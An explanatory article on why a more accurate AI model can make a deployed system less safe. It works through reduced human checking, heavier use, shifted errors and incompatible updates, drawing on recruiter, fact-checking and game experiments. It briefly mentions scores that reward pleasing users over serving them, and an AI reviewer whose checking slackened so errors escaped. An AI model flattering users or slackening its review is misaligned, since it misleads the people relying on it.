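# When improving a model's measured performance makes the deployed system less safe

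## How a better score can go with more harm

AI developers compare versions of a model by running them through the same tests. A test might be a set of medical questions with known answers, a batch of dangerous requests that the model should decline, or a count of how often users click a thumbs-up. The score on such tests is the model's *measured performance*. A version with a higher score is usually safer to release, as most people assume, but sometimes it does more damage than the old one.

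A better score can go with more harm because the model is only one part of the system that does good or harm. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays also has radiologists who review the program's output, rules about when they may overrule it, and a certain number of scans a day. The *deployed system* consists of the model, its users and overseers, the safeguards around it, its permissions and the amount of work people give it. *System risk* is the expected harm from the deployed system over some period, such as a year. A test can measure the model's error rate, but system risk also depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for and who oversees it.

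### The accounting

Four factors multiply to give the harm:

expected harm = number of uses × rate of harmful errors × share not caught × severity

*Exposure* is the number of uses together with the kind of task. A harmful error is an output that would do damage if someone acted on it. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that a person or a safeguard stops in time. *Severity* is the average harm from an error that gets through, and it varies widely with the setting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

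A benchmark, a standard test with fixed scoring, usually measures only the error rate. It often measures even that crudely, counting a wrong capital city and a tenfold overdose as one error each.

Here is an example with made-up figures, in which severity stays constant.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Rate of harmful errors | 2% | 1% |
| Harmful errors | 20,000 | 15,000 |
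| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| Caught | 18,000 | 10,500 |
| Not caught | 2,000 | 4,500 |

The new model has half the error rate of the old one, yet harm more than doubles, mainly because people catch a smaller share of the errors. When the catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, the share of errors that get through triples, from 10% to 30%. If use had grown by half and people had still caught 90% of errors, only 1,500 would have got through, which is fewer than before. At the new level of use, the whole benefit of the halved error rate disappears once the catch rate falls below about 87%. The better the checking was to begin with, the smaller the drop needed to cancel the benefit. If people had caught 99% of errors and use had stayed the same, a drop to 98% would have cancelled a halving of the error rate.

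Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, uses nearly the same accounting (volume times error probability times the share undetected) and observes that an institution can respond only to the errors it detects. In the example, caught errors fall from 18,000 to 10,500. A manager who saw only the incident log would see a drop of over 40% and conclude that the upgrade had gone well.

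The formula leaves out benefits, so a rise in system risk doesn't settle whether a release was a mistake. It also leaves out what the system replaced. If people had been doing the work of the extra 500,000 uses by hand, with a higher rate of uncaught errors, total harm may have fallen even though harm from this system rose. Naito argues that in high-stakes fields the absolute number of failures is what matters, however AI compares with humans. That seems right only where the extra uses are new activity. With these two qualifications, the formula can serve as a test before release (see "How to measure the risk of the deployed system").

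### Four routes from improvement to harm

If the factors were independent, halving the error rate would always halve the harm. They aren't, and an improvement can go with more harm by any of these routes:

- People check less. The model is right so often that its users stop looking closely, and the catch rate falls.
- People use the model more, or hand it riskier tasks, because it has become good enough to be worth using there.
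- The errors move. There are fewer of them, but they now turn up where they cost more or where nobody expects them.
- The score rewards the wrong thing, such as answers that please users over answers that serve them.

A bad measure is a different problem from the rest. If the score rewards the wrong thing, the model never improved in the sense that mattered, and the remedy is a better test. Reduced checking and heavier use can cause harm even when the test is flawless and the model really does make half as many errors, because no test of the model alone measures either factor. Moved errors fall in between. The average error rate may be accurate, but a test that weighted errors by the harm they cause would detect part of the change.

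*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models why workers may check an AI's answers less as the AI improves. A worker receives an answer that is wrong with probability *p* and chooses how much effort to put into checking it. If that effort finds a fraction *q* of the errors, the submitted answer is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Checking improves the answer only when the AI was wrong, so a worker paid for correct answers gains from checking in proportion to *p*. Halving *p* halves the reward for the same effort. An employer who pays a flat rate per correct answer must raise the expected payment at least in proportion to 1/*p* to keep effort up. For more elaborate schemes that still depend only on accuracy, the paper proves a lower bound on the payment that grows more slowly, but still without limit, as *p* approaches zero. The model assumes that workers care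 only about pay and effort, whereas a radiologist also has professional and ethical reasons to check a scan.

Experiments confirm that people often accept an AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which the model had low confidence, and some of them saw its suggestions. Those who did adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, the assisted group scored about 5 percentage points above the unassisted group, a difference within the range of chance, so the result isn't evidence that the suggestions did harm. The comparison also didn't vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether people check less as a model improves.

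In a slower version of the same route, people lose the skill to check the AI's work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people keep their skill by handling cases where the AI fails and lose it when they leave the work to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure and γ is how fast idle skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must work 67% of cases when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time, at which point there is little reason to use the AI. The effect depends on the assumption that people learn less from confirming a correct answer than from diagnosing a wrong one, and it would vanish if they learned equally from both.

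Naito gives the simplest case of heavier use increasing harm. With AI's help, developers send a review agency three times as many applications as before, and the agency, which has improved its screening, makes mistakes half as often. It therefore approves 50% more harmful applications than before. Heavier use can also lower the catch rate, because reviewers have a limited number of hours. When volume times the time needed per item exceeds those hours, they skip items or skim them. Volume can rise quickly, as it did when patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before. The trade press linked that jump to AI drafting. Naito exempts settings such as diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls its own caseload and checking may keep up.

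Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale, so a system competent enough to be trusted routinely may be the more dangerous one. The paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how often this happens.

As a model becomes more accurate and its errors become rarer, people may also be more likely to miss each remaining error, even if they try just as hard to find it. Naito cites research on visual search in which people disproportionately missed targets that seldom appeared.

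### Where the idea comes from

The worry about inattentive overseers predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants and flight decks where automatic equipment did the routine work and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. Designers had installed the equipment because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to check that it was working, which Bainbridge thought nearly impossible. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour, and operators stop monitoring effectively once the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Managers could make the operator keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Meanwhile, the operator's manual skill decays, and automatic control can mask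 a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

The paper analyses the operator's job and does not compare accident rates, so it doesn't show that automated plants were more dangerous than manual ones. It also reports an opposite case, in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

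Economists were debating a related idea at the time, and they did have accident data. Peltzman (1975), in *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, started from engineering studies which implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices that the law required in cars. But Peltzman's own analysis found no overall reduction in deaths. Fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did, which is consistent with drivers taking more risks because they felt protected. This is *risk compensation*, in which a safety measure makes people less careful and their behaviour cancels some or all of the protection.

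Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted. After correcting what he considered inappropriate death rates and proxy measures, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths, and saw no evidence of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers did compensate somewhat by taking more risks, but that the engineering gains were much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, concluded that wearing belts reduces deaths overall, though by less than the US government estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensate. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that analysis to 2019. Laws that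 let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not change in most versions of the analysis, but rose in a few, mainly those that weighted states by population.

In a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the original study "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics dispute the size of the response, not the theory. Robertson disputed both. Research on other precautions also tends to find a partial effect. For example, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask.

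Even Peltzman's contested result was an offset of about 100%, which leaves total deaths unchanged. For a better AI model to raise total harm, the offset has to exceed 100%, and the road-safety literature offers little precedent for that. But many AI systems differ from cars in an important way, because the person whose attention slackens is the safeguard, whereas a seat belt works whether or not the driver is paying attention.

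The third source concerns AI directly. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, such as in email scanners.

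The essay is primarily about misuse, though people sometimes apply its argument more broadly. It says the argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures. It excludes over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice from its scope, and says that studying the models makes sense for such harms. It also lists exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful however it is used. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The accounting is compatible with both positions. The error rate is one of its factors, and lowering that rate helps if the other factors stay the same.

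### The presumption in favour of accuracy

Most gains in accuracy probably do reduce harm. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. An accident requires both to miss the same hazard. If their misses are independent, that happens 6% of the time, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. The researcher could then become less careful and spot only a third of the hazards before the pair did worse than the researcher used to do alone. But the misses are not independent if the researcher relies on the AI's judgment, and someone who adopts the AI's wrong answer 61% of the time isn't providing a separate check.

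The harm that inattention can cause is also limited. In the worked example, the old system let through harmful errors in 0.2% of uses (2% times the 10% not caught). If a new model's error rate is below 0.2%, its users could stop checking altogether and each use would still be safer than before, provided that the errors are no more severe. The danger is at intermediate error rates, which are low enough that people check less but still too high for that to be safe.

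Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done jointly with an AI. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves their joint output. If the worker underrates it, output still improves, but more slowly. Greater capability can lower output only when the worker overrates the AI, and then only over a certain range. The model measures successful work rather than harm, but it suggests checking whether people trust the AI beyond its actual ability.

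Anyone who says that an improvement made things worse therefore has to show that it set off one of the routes and that the resulting harm was larger than the gain. A drop in checking is not enough to show this. If the catch rate in the example had fallen from 90% to 81% while use stayed at a million, slightly fewer errors would still have gone uncaught with the more accurate model, 1,900 instead of 2,000.

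## Recruiters who were given a more accurate AI

Economists call it *effort crowding-out* when people check an AI's advice less as the AI becomes more accurate or more confident. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, is a well-known attempt to show that this effect can outweigh the benefit of better advice. It presents a theoretical model in which a more accurate AI leads a person to make more mistakes, then tests the model on professional recruiters. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did slightly worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. The model's logic holds up, but the experiment supports it less firmly than most retellings suggest.

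### How the model works

A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good enough to hire. An AI gives the application a score s between 0 and 1, and its precision, a, determines how well the scores separate good candidates from weak ones. A good candidate's score has the probability density a·s^(a−1), and a weak candidate's has the mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1). When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both, so the AI is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and weak candidates' scores near 0.

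The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability that the candidate is good, called the posterior. If half of all candidates are good, it is

posterior = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can now go along with the AI or study the application, which takes effort C and in this model always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the posterior is 0.9, going along with the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking is worth 0.1, and a recruiter whose C is 0.2 won't check. This recruiter checks only when the posterior is between C and 1 − C, here 0.2 and 0.8.

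The posterior reaches 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, at the score

s* = 4^(1/(a−1)) / (1 + 4^(1/(a−1)))

The recruiter and AI together make a mistake only if a weak candidate scores above s* or a good one scores below 1 − s*. The chance is (1−s*)^a for either type of candidate, so that is their overall error rate. The AI alone, recommending everyone who scores above 0.5, would be wrong with probability 0.5^a.

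| Precision a | AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | AI's errors caught | Pair is right | Recruiter's payoff, net of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% of cases | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2.4 | 81% | 43% of cases | 77% | 95.6% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% of cases | 61% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

When a rises from 1.5 to 2.4, the AI makes about half as many errors, but the recruiter misses 23% of them instead of 4%, so the pair makes three times as many mistakes. When a rises to 5, the recruiter checks almost nothing and catches an even smaller share, but the AI errs so rarely that the pair makes fewer mistakes anyway. The pair's accuracy is therefore a U-shaped function of the AI's precision. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and perfect again when the AI never errs. With C at 0.2, the pair is least accurate when the AI alone is right about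 80% of the time.

The recruiter's own payoff rises all the way down the table, because a recruiter who understands the AI could always ignore the extra precision and behave as before. The recruiter accepts a few more mistakes in exchange for much less work. If those mistakes harm the employer or the candidates far more than they harm the recruiter, the more accurate AI can do harm overall even though the person using it is better off.

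*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that informative advice cannot worsen the decisions of people who share the organisation's goals and weigh evidence correctly. But it can worsen the decisions of people who share those goals but count the same evidence twice. Even a diligent recruiter might do this by treating the AI's approval as an independent second opinion when both were impressed by the same degree.

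In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underrate the AI make better decisions because they check more. A recruiter who believed an AI's precision was 1.5 when it was really 2.4 would check 86% of cases and be right 99.9% of the time. Overrating the AI is dangerous. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model that reviewed another AI's financial drafts. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was 3%, though it was really 30%, it made about seven fewer look-ups per draft and had an escape rate of 22.5%, compared with zero otherwise. The reviewer was an AI, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about people.

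The U shape depends heavily on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Under that assumption, a person who makes an effort is better than any imperfect AI, and overruling the AI never does damage. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and expects a J shape instead if checking only improves accuracy, because people working without useful advice would then make mistakes too.

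In the model, even with perfect checking, an AI that is right 85% of the time can be a better or worse partner than one that is right 75% of the time, depending on C. With C at 0.1, the 85% AI gives the worse result (98.4% against 99.0%). With C at 0.2, the two are almost equal (95.9% against 96.0%), and with C at 0.3, the 85% AI gives the better result (92.9% against 91.0%). Nobody measured C for the recruiters, so either outcome of the experiment would have been consistent with the theory.

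### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer.

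Each recruiter was randomly assigned no AI, a program that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the truth. The two imperfect programs came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers competed to predict the same test scores. The recruiters read a description of their program, including its accuracy. They judged four applications unaided and eight with the program, learning after each whether they were right, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The main results cover those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

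The table adds the paper's estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters who had none.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on the 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

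The 10-point scale combines whether each decision was correct with the recruiter's stated confidence in it. A decision made with extreme confidence scores 10 if correct and 1 if wrong.

On right-or-wrong accuracy, the two imperfect AIs were one percentage point apart. If they had been equally helpful, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.51 or 0.52, depending on the statistical controls). On the 10-point scale the gap was 0.21 points, which is right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06). The difference in time was far too large to be explained by chance. The difference in clicks, which recruiters used to open parts of an application, was not significant.

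Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the 75% AI made recruiters take 50% longer. Recruiters with the 75% AI didn't open significantly more of the application, so perhaps they spent the extra time weighing a doubtful recommendation against their own view. These times don't quite support the suggestion in the paper's title that the better AI sent people to sleep.

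The follow rates allow rough estimates of how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but these deserve little weight. Recruiters with the 75% AI followed it in 53% of cases and were right in 75.4%, which implies that they overruled about 95% of its errors and about 31% of its correct recommendations. The same arithmetic for the 85% AI implies that recruiters overruled only about half of its errors and 22% of its correct recommendations. That would be a steep fall in the share of errors caught, as the theory predicts. But people who get 72% right unaided are unlikely to spot 95% of a program's errors. And if recruiters had ignored the 75% AI completely, and their mistakes had been unrelated to its own, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by coincidence, more than the reported 53%. So at least one of these figures is noisy or measures something slightly different.

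The 85% AI was wrong in about 15% of cases, whereas the recruiters using it were wrong in 25.6%. Even if they adopted every one of its errors, more than 10 points of their error rate came from rejecting correct advice. The accounting in the previous section omits these errors because it assumes that a person who checks an AI can only remove mistakes.

The paper also reports that the benefit of the 75% AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. It raised their accuracy by 0.29 points on the 10-point scale, compared with 0.12 for inexperienced recruiters. But the estimate for the inexperienced group is so imprecise that the two effects could easily be equal. The abstract also states that recruiters learned to work with the 75% AI and improved, but the benefit was nearly the same in the first 16 scored applications as in the last 16.

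### Collins's objections

The economist's story spread well beyond economics. Ethan Mollick wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or none. Collins (2024) quoted that passage in *Human-AI collaboration* and checked the paper's results table. He found the same accuracy figures there (72.3% with no AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better) and concluded that the three groups had performed about equally. The group with the better AI was slightly more accurate than the group with none.

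Collins also pointed out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% AI were told that it had performed "very well", had made "a few mistakes" and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. Those with the 75% AI were told that it had performed "well", had made "some mistakes" and was right in the "large majority". Any of these phrases could have made people more or less careful. He suspected that the percentages had no effect, and proposed repeating the experiment with the wordings mixed. If a less enthusiastic description of the better AI kept recruiters alert, it would solve the problem without making the AI less accurate.

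Because Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random, the difference in time was almost certainly caused by what the groups received. But each group received a program and a description together, which is a serious flaw for anyone interested in the effect of accuracy itself. The practice rounds do little to separate the two. In eight applications, a recruiter would on average have seen the 75% AI make 2 errors and the 85% AI make 1.2, a difference too small for most people to notice.

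Collins's more radical objection was that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this, rather than "thinking about getting recruiters to pay attention." The 85% AI on its own would have beaten the unaided recruiters and both groups with an imperfect AI, and would have tied with the recruiters who had the perfect one. Other research gives him some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfectly attentive checker could add little.

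The experiment left out some reasons real employers have to keep recruiters. Recruiters may have information about a job that the software lacks, and applicants can tailor their CVs to get past an algorithm. The theory applies best in those settings, because a person's effort adds something the AI cannot supply. The experiment tested the theory on a task where the people were worse than either program, which is nearly the opposite of the theory's assumption.

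Collins expected the accuracy result not to replicate but was more optimistic about the time and effort results. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* described the study's results as "clear and striking", still citing the 2022 working paper.

### Fact-checkers with an AI

A later and much larger experiment also found that AI crowded out human effort, but it found no loss of accuracy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studied people who judged whether statements were true. Its central quantity, V(x), is the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI's estimate x of the probability that the statement is true. The estimates are calibrated, meaning that 70% of statements with an estimate of 0.7 are true.

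The shape of V shows whether better advice can lead to worse decisions. In the recruiting model with C at 0.2, V is 1 for every x from 0.2 to 0.8, because the person checks and always finds the truth. Just above 0.8 the person stops checking and V drops to 0.8, then rises towards 1 as x approaches 1. Suppose an AI gives two candidates a 0.7 chance each of being good, and an upgrade lets it tell them apart, so that it reports 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The upgraded AI is more informative, but the expected accuracy of the decisions falls from 100% to 95% because the person no longer checks the first candidate.

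Such a loss is impossible if V is *convex*, meaning that its value midway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. More informative advice replaces middling estimates with more extreme ones, so with a convex V it cannot lower average accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that the recruiters' results would require a V that is not convex. This reasoning assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI phrases it or which AI it comes from.

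They estimated V in July 2024 from 1,501 online participants, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. People were right about 62% of the time when the AI's estimate was 0.5, 73% when it was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81. The curve looked convex, and a formal test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96).

Participants did adjust their effort to the AI, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. In a second round, with about 2,000 new participants, showing people the AI's estimates reduced their effort by roughly a tenth, whether the researchers measured time, clicks on a search link or reported use of outside sources. Accuracy nonetheless rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The researchers estimated that the lost effort lowered people's chance of reaching the right answer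 from their own information alone, without the AI's estimate, by about 0.1 percentage points overall. The loss was 2.7 points for statements that the AI gave a less than 25% chance of being true, still well below what people gained from the advice.

The participants' main mistake was trusting themselves too much. When the AI's score was above 0.69 or below 0.33, they would have done better to copy it than to decide for themselves. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1. Like the recruiters, they lost a good deal of accuracy by rejecting good advice.

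GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. Using the same method, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people advised by Sol would be right 83.0% of the time, up from 74.1% with GPT-4o on the same sample. A 13-point improvement in the AI's accuracy would therefore improve the person's by about 9 points. The best arrangement the researchers found would leave people the 13.9% of statements on which the AI is least sure, and would reach 86.7% accuracy, hardly better than the AI alone. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors they inspected were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

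The forecast assumes that people would respond to an estimate such as 0.8 from Sol as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o in 2024, which may not be true. Someone who has learned over months that an AI is almost never wrong may scrutinise its doubtful answers less than a newcomer would. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested 577 people with an AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time and found that seeing more errors made them use it less, so experience with a model does change behaviour. The fact-checking study varied one AI's confidence from statement to statement, not the accuracy of the whole program as the recruiting study did, so a convex V for a particular AI doesn't prove that people would stay as careful with a better one.

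### When to prefer the less accurate AI

If crowding-out outweighed the gain in some workplace, the employer might be better off buying the weaker AI. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans examined that choice in a theoretical paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains that the choice depends largely on who has the final say. People work harder to gather information when the decision is theirs, so an organisation may want to leave it to them even if the AI would decide better. If the AI decides and people correct its errors, an AI that is wrong often enough to keep them alert may work better.

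The paper finds that an AI whose decisions employees dislike can be useful, because it gives them a reason to put in the effort to change the outcome they would otherwise get. Athey's example is a manager who prefers to hire people of a similar background. An unbiased AI might lead this manager to read every application, but in order to argue for the favoured candidates, which defeats the employer's purpose. Letting the AI overrule the manager would remove the bias, but also the manager's motivation to make an effort.

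In the recruiting model, going back to a weaker AI (precision 1.5 instead of 2.4) raises the pair's accuracy by about 3 points, but the recruiter has to check 90% of applications instead of 43%. That is worthwhile only if the total harm from a mistake is more than about three times the harm to the recruiter. The employer could instead keep the better AI and double the recruiter's reward for being right. The recruiter would then check 62% of applications and the pair would be right 98.5% of the time, almost exactly the same accuracy as with the weaker AI, with about two-thirds of the checking.

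However, Yin and colleagues showed that such rewards become expensive as the AI's errors become rare. They credit Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon with the original version of this result, the "human-AI contracting paradox". The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists the ways a rational manager might respond: delay adopting the better AI, drop human oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI. Bastani and Cachon also argue for AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy reached 74.7% when the AI settled the statements it was confident about and people who never saw its estimates judged the rest. That was more accurate than either the AI alone or people deciding every case with its advice, and nobody had to check an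 answer that was almost certainly right.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that people put less work into a case when an AI seems reliable. The effect on time was large among the recruiters, despite the confusion over wording, and it appeared again among fact-checkers when the AI was confident.

The evidence that the lost effort can outweigh the benefit of better advice is much weaker. It consists of a model showing that this is possible and one comparison between two groups of about 40 recruiters, in which the effect was borderline on one measure of accuracy and absent on the other. The p-value for right-or-wrong decisions implies a margin of about 3 points either way, so the 85% AI could have made recruiters anywhere from about 4 points less accurate than the 75% AI did to about 2 points more accurate. The data do suggest that little or none of the AI's 10-point improvement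 carried over to the recruiters' decisions. Recruiters who rejected its correct recommendations contributed to this at least as much as any who had stopped paying attention.

The study also measured only interview decisions, made in a session of about an hour, and not actual harm. It was too short to detect any loss of skill, which takes longer to develop (see "Computer-assisted cancer screening"), or the inattention that may set in when people such as drivers go months without seeing an error (see "Test cars and driver assistance: fewer false alarms, less attentive drivers"). A more convincing test would describe both AIs in the same words, give people real information that the AI lacks, and run long enough for them to form their own view of how often it fails. Until someone runs such a test, a hospital or an employer has good reason to measure what its staff do after an upgrade, but this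 experiment alone is not a good reason to turn down the more accurate model.

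## A more accurate update whose errors fall in new places

People who use a model for long enough learn where it tends to go wrong and concentrate their checking there. An update can make that knowledge obsolete. Users then check as much as before but in the wrong places, unlike in effort crowding-out (see "Recruiters who were given a more accurate AI"), where they become less careful.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues make this argument in two 2019 papers, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and the shorter *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. In their example, a program predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, and a doctor uses it to choose patients for a costly support scheme. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes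 errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, keeps trusting the program, and makes the wrong decision for some of those patients.

The example is invented, and such an update does harm only if the doctor knew the old version's weaknesses well. Per 1,000 patients, the old version makes 50 errors and the new one 20. In the worst case, all 20 fall on elderly patients and the doctor catches none. Even then, more errors get through than before only if the doctor had been catching over 30 of the old 50. A doctor who followed wrong advice as often as the participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (61% of the time) would have let about 30 of the old errors through, so the update would be an improvement wherever its errors fell. A doctor with a year's experience should catch more errors than that.

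### The compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that rely on the updated component keep working. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people. An update is fully compatible if the new model is right wherever the old model was right. Few updates meet that standard, so they measure how close an update comes:

compatibility score = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

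Suppose a user handles 1,000 cases. The old model gets 200 wrong, all of a kind the user knows to check, and checking always reveals the right answer. The new model gets only 150 wrong, but 100 of those are of a kind the user trusts the model to get right.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Errors where the user checks | 200 | 50 |
| Errors where the user trusts the model | 0 | 100 |
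| Errors that get through | 0 | 100 |

The old model was right in 800 cases and the new one is right in 700 of those, so the compatibility score is 87.5%. Despite this fairly high score, the catch rate has fallen from 100% to 33%. The user is also wasting effort, because the new model is right in 150 of the 200 cases the user still checks.

If the score is 100%, the new model makes only errors that the old model also made, so a user who keeps checking the same cases can't let more errors through than before. A low score is harder to interpret, because it gives equal weight to every case that only the old model got right, whether or not anyone relied on the model there. Someone who checks everything loses nothing from an incompatible update. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a looser kind of compatibility for each user, which requires the new model to preserve the old one's correct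 answers only where that user trusts it. But a developer with thousands of users can rarely find out when each of them trusts the model.

### A game with an AI called Marvin

To test the argument on people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which players label objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin. In each round, Marvin suggests a label. A player who accepts it gains $0.04 if it is right and loses $0.16 if it is wrong. The player can instead have the game work out the true answer, which earns nothing. The true labels are random, so nobody can become good at spotting defects, but Marvin's errors follow a pattern, such as failing on blue squares. Because Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting its labels earns nothing on average, so players can make money only by learning when to trust it.

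The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group of players got an update that kept the same pattern of errors. A second got a compatible update, which narrowed the pattern (to small blue squares, for example), and a third got an incompatible one, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to label correctly. The compatible update raised players' scores, but the incompatible one left players worse off than no update because they had to learn the pattern again. Their performance dropped after the change and later levelled off.

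The payoffs help explain why players lost the benefit of a five-point gain. In the 1,000 cases above, a player who knows the old model perfectly earns 3.2 cents a round. Just after the update, the same habits earn 1.2 cents, and a player who has learned the new pattern perfectly earns 3.4 cents. Each round on the old habits therefore costs 2 cents, while each round after relearning gains only 0.2 cents, so a player who took 50 rounds to relearn would need another 500 to break even. With 75 rounds left, the player would have to relearn within about seven, although an error in the cases where the player trusts the model turns up only once in ten rounds. If the game's incompatible update resembled this example, players could hardly have come out ahead in so few rounds.

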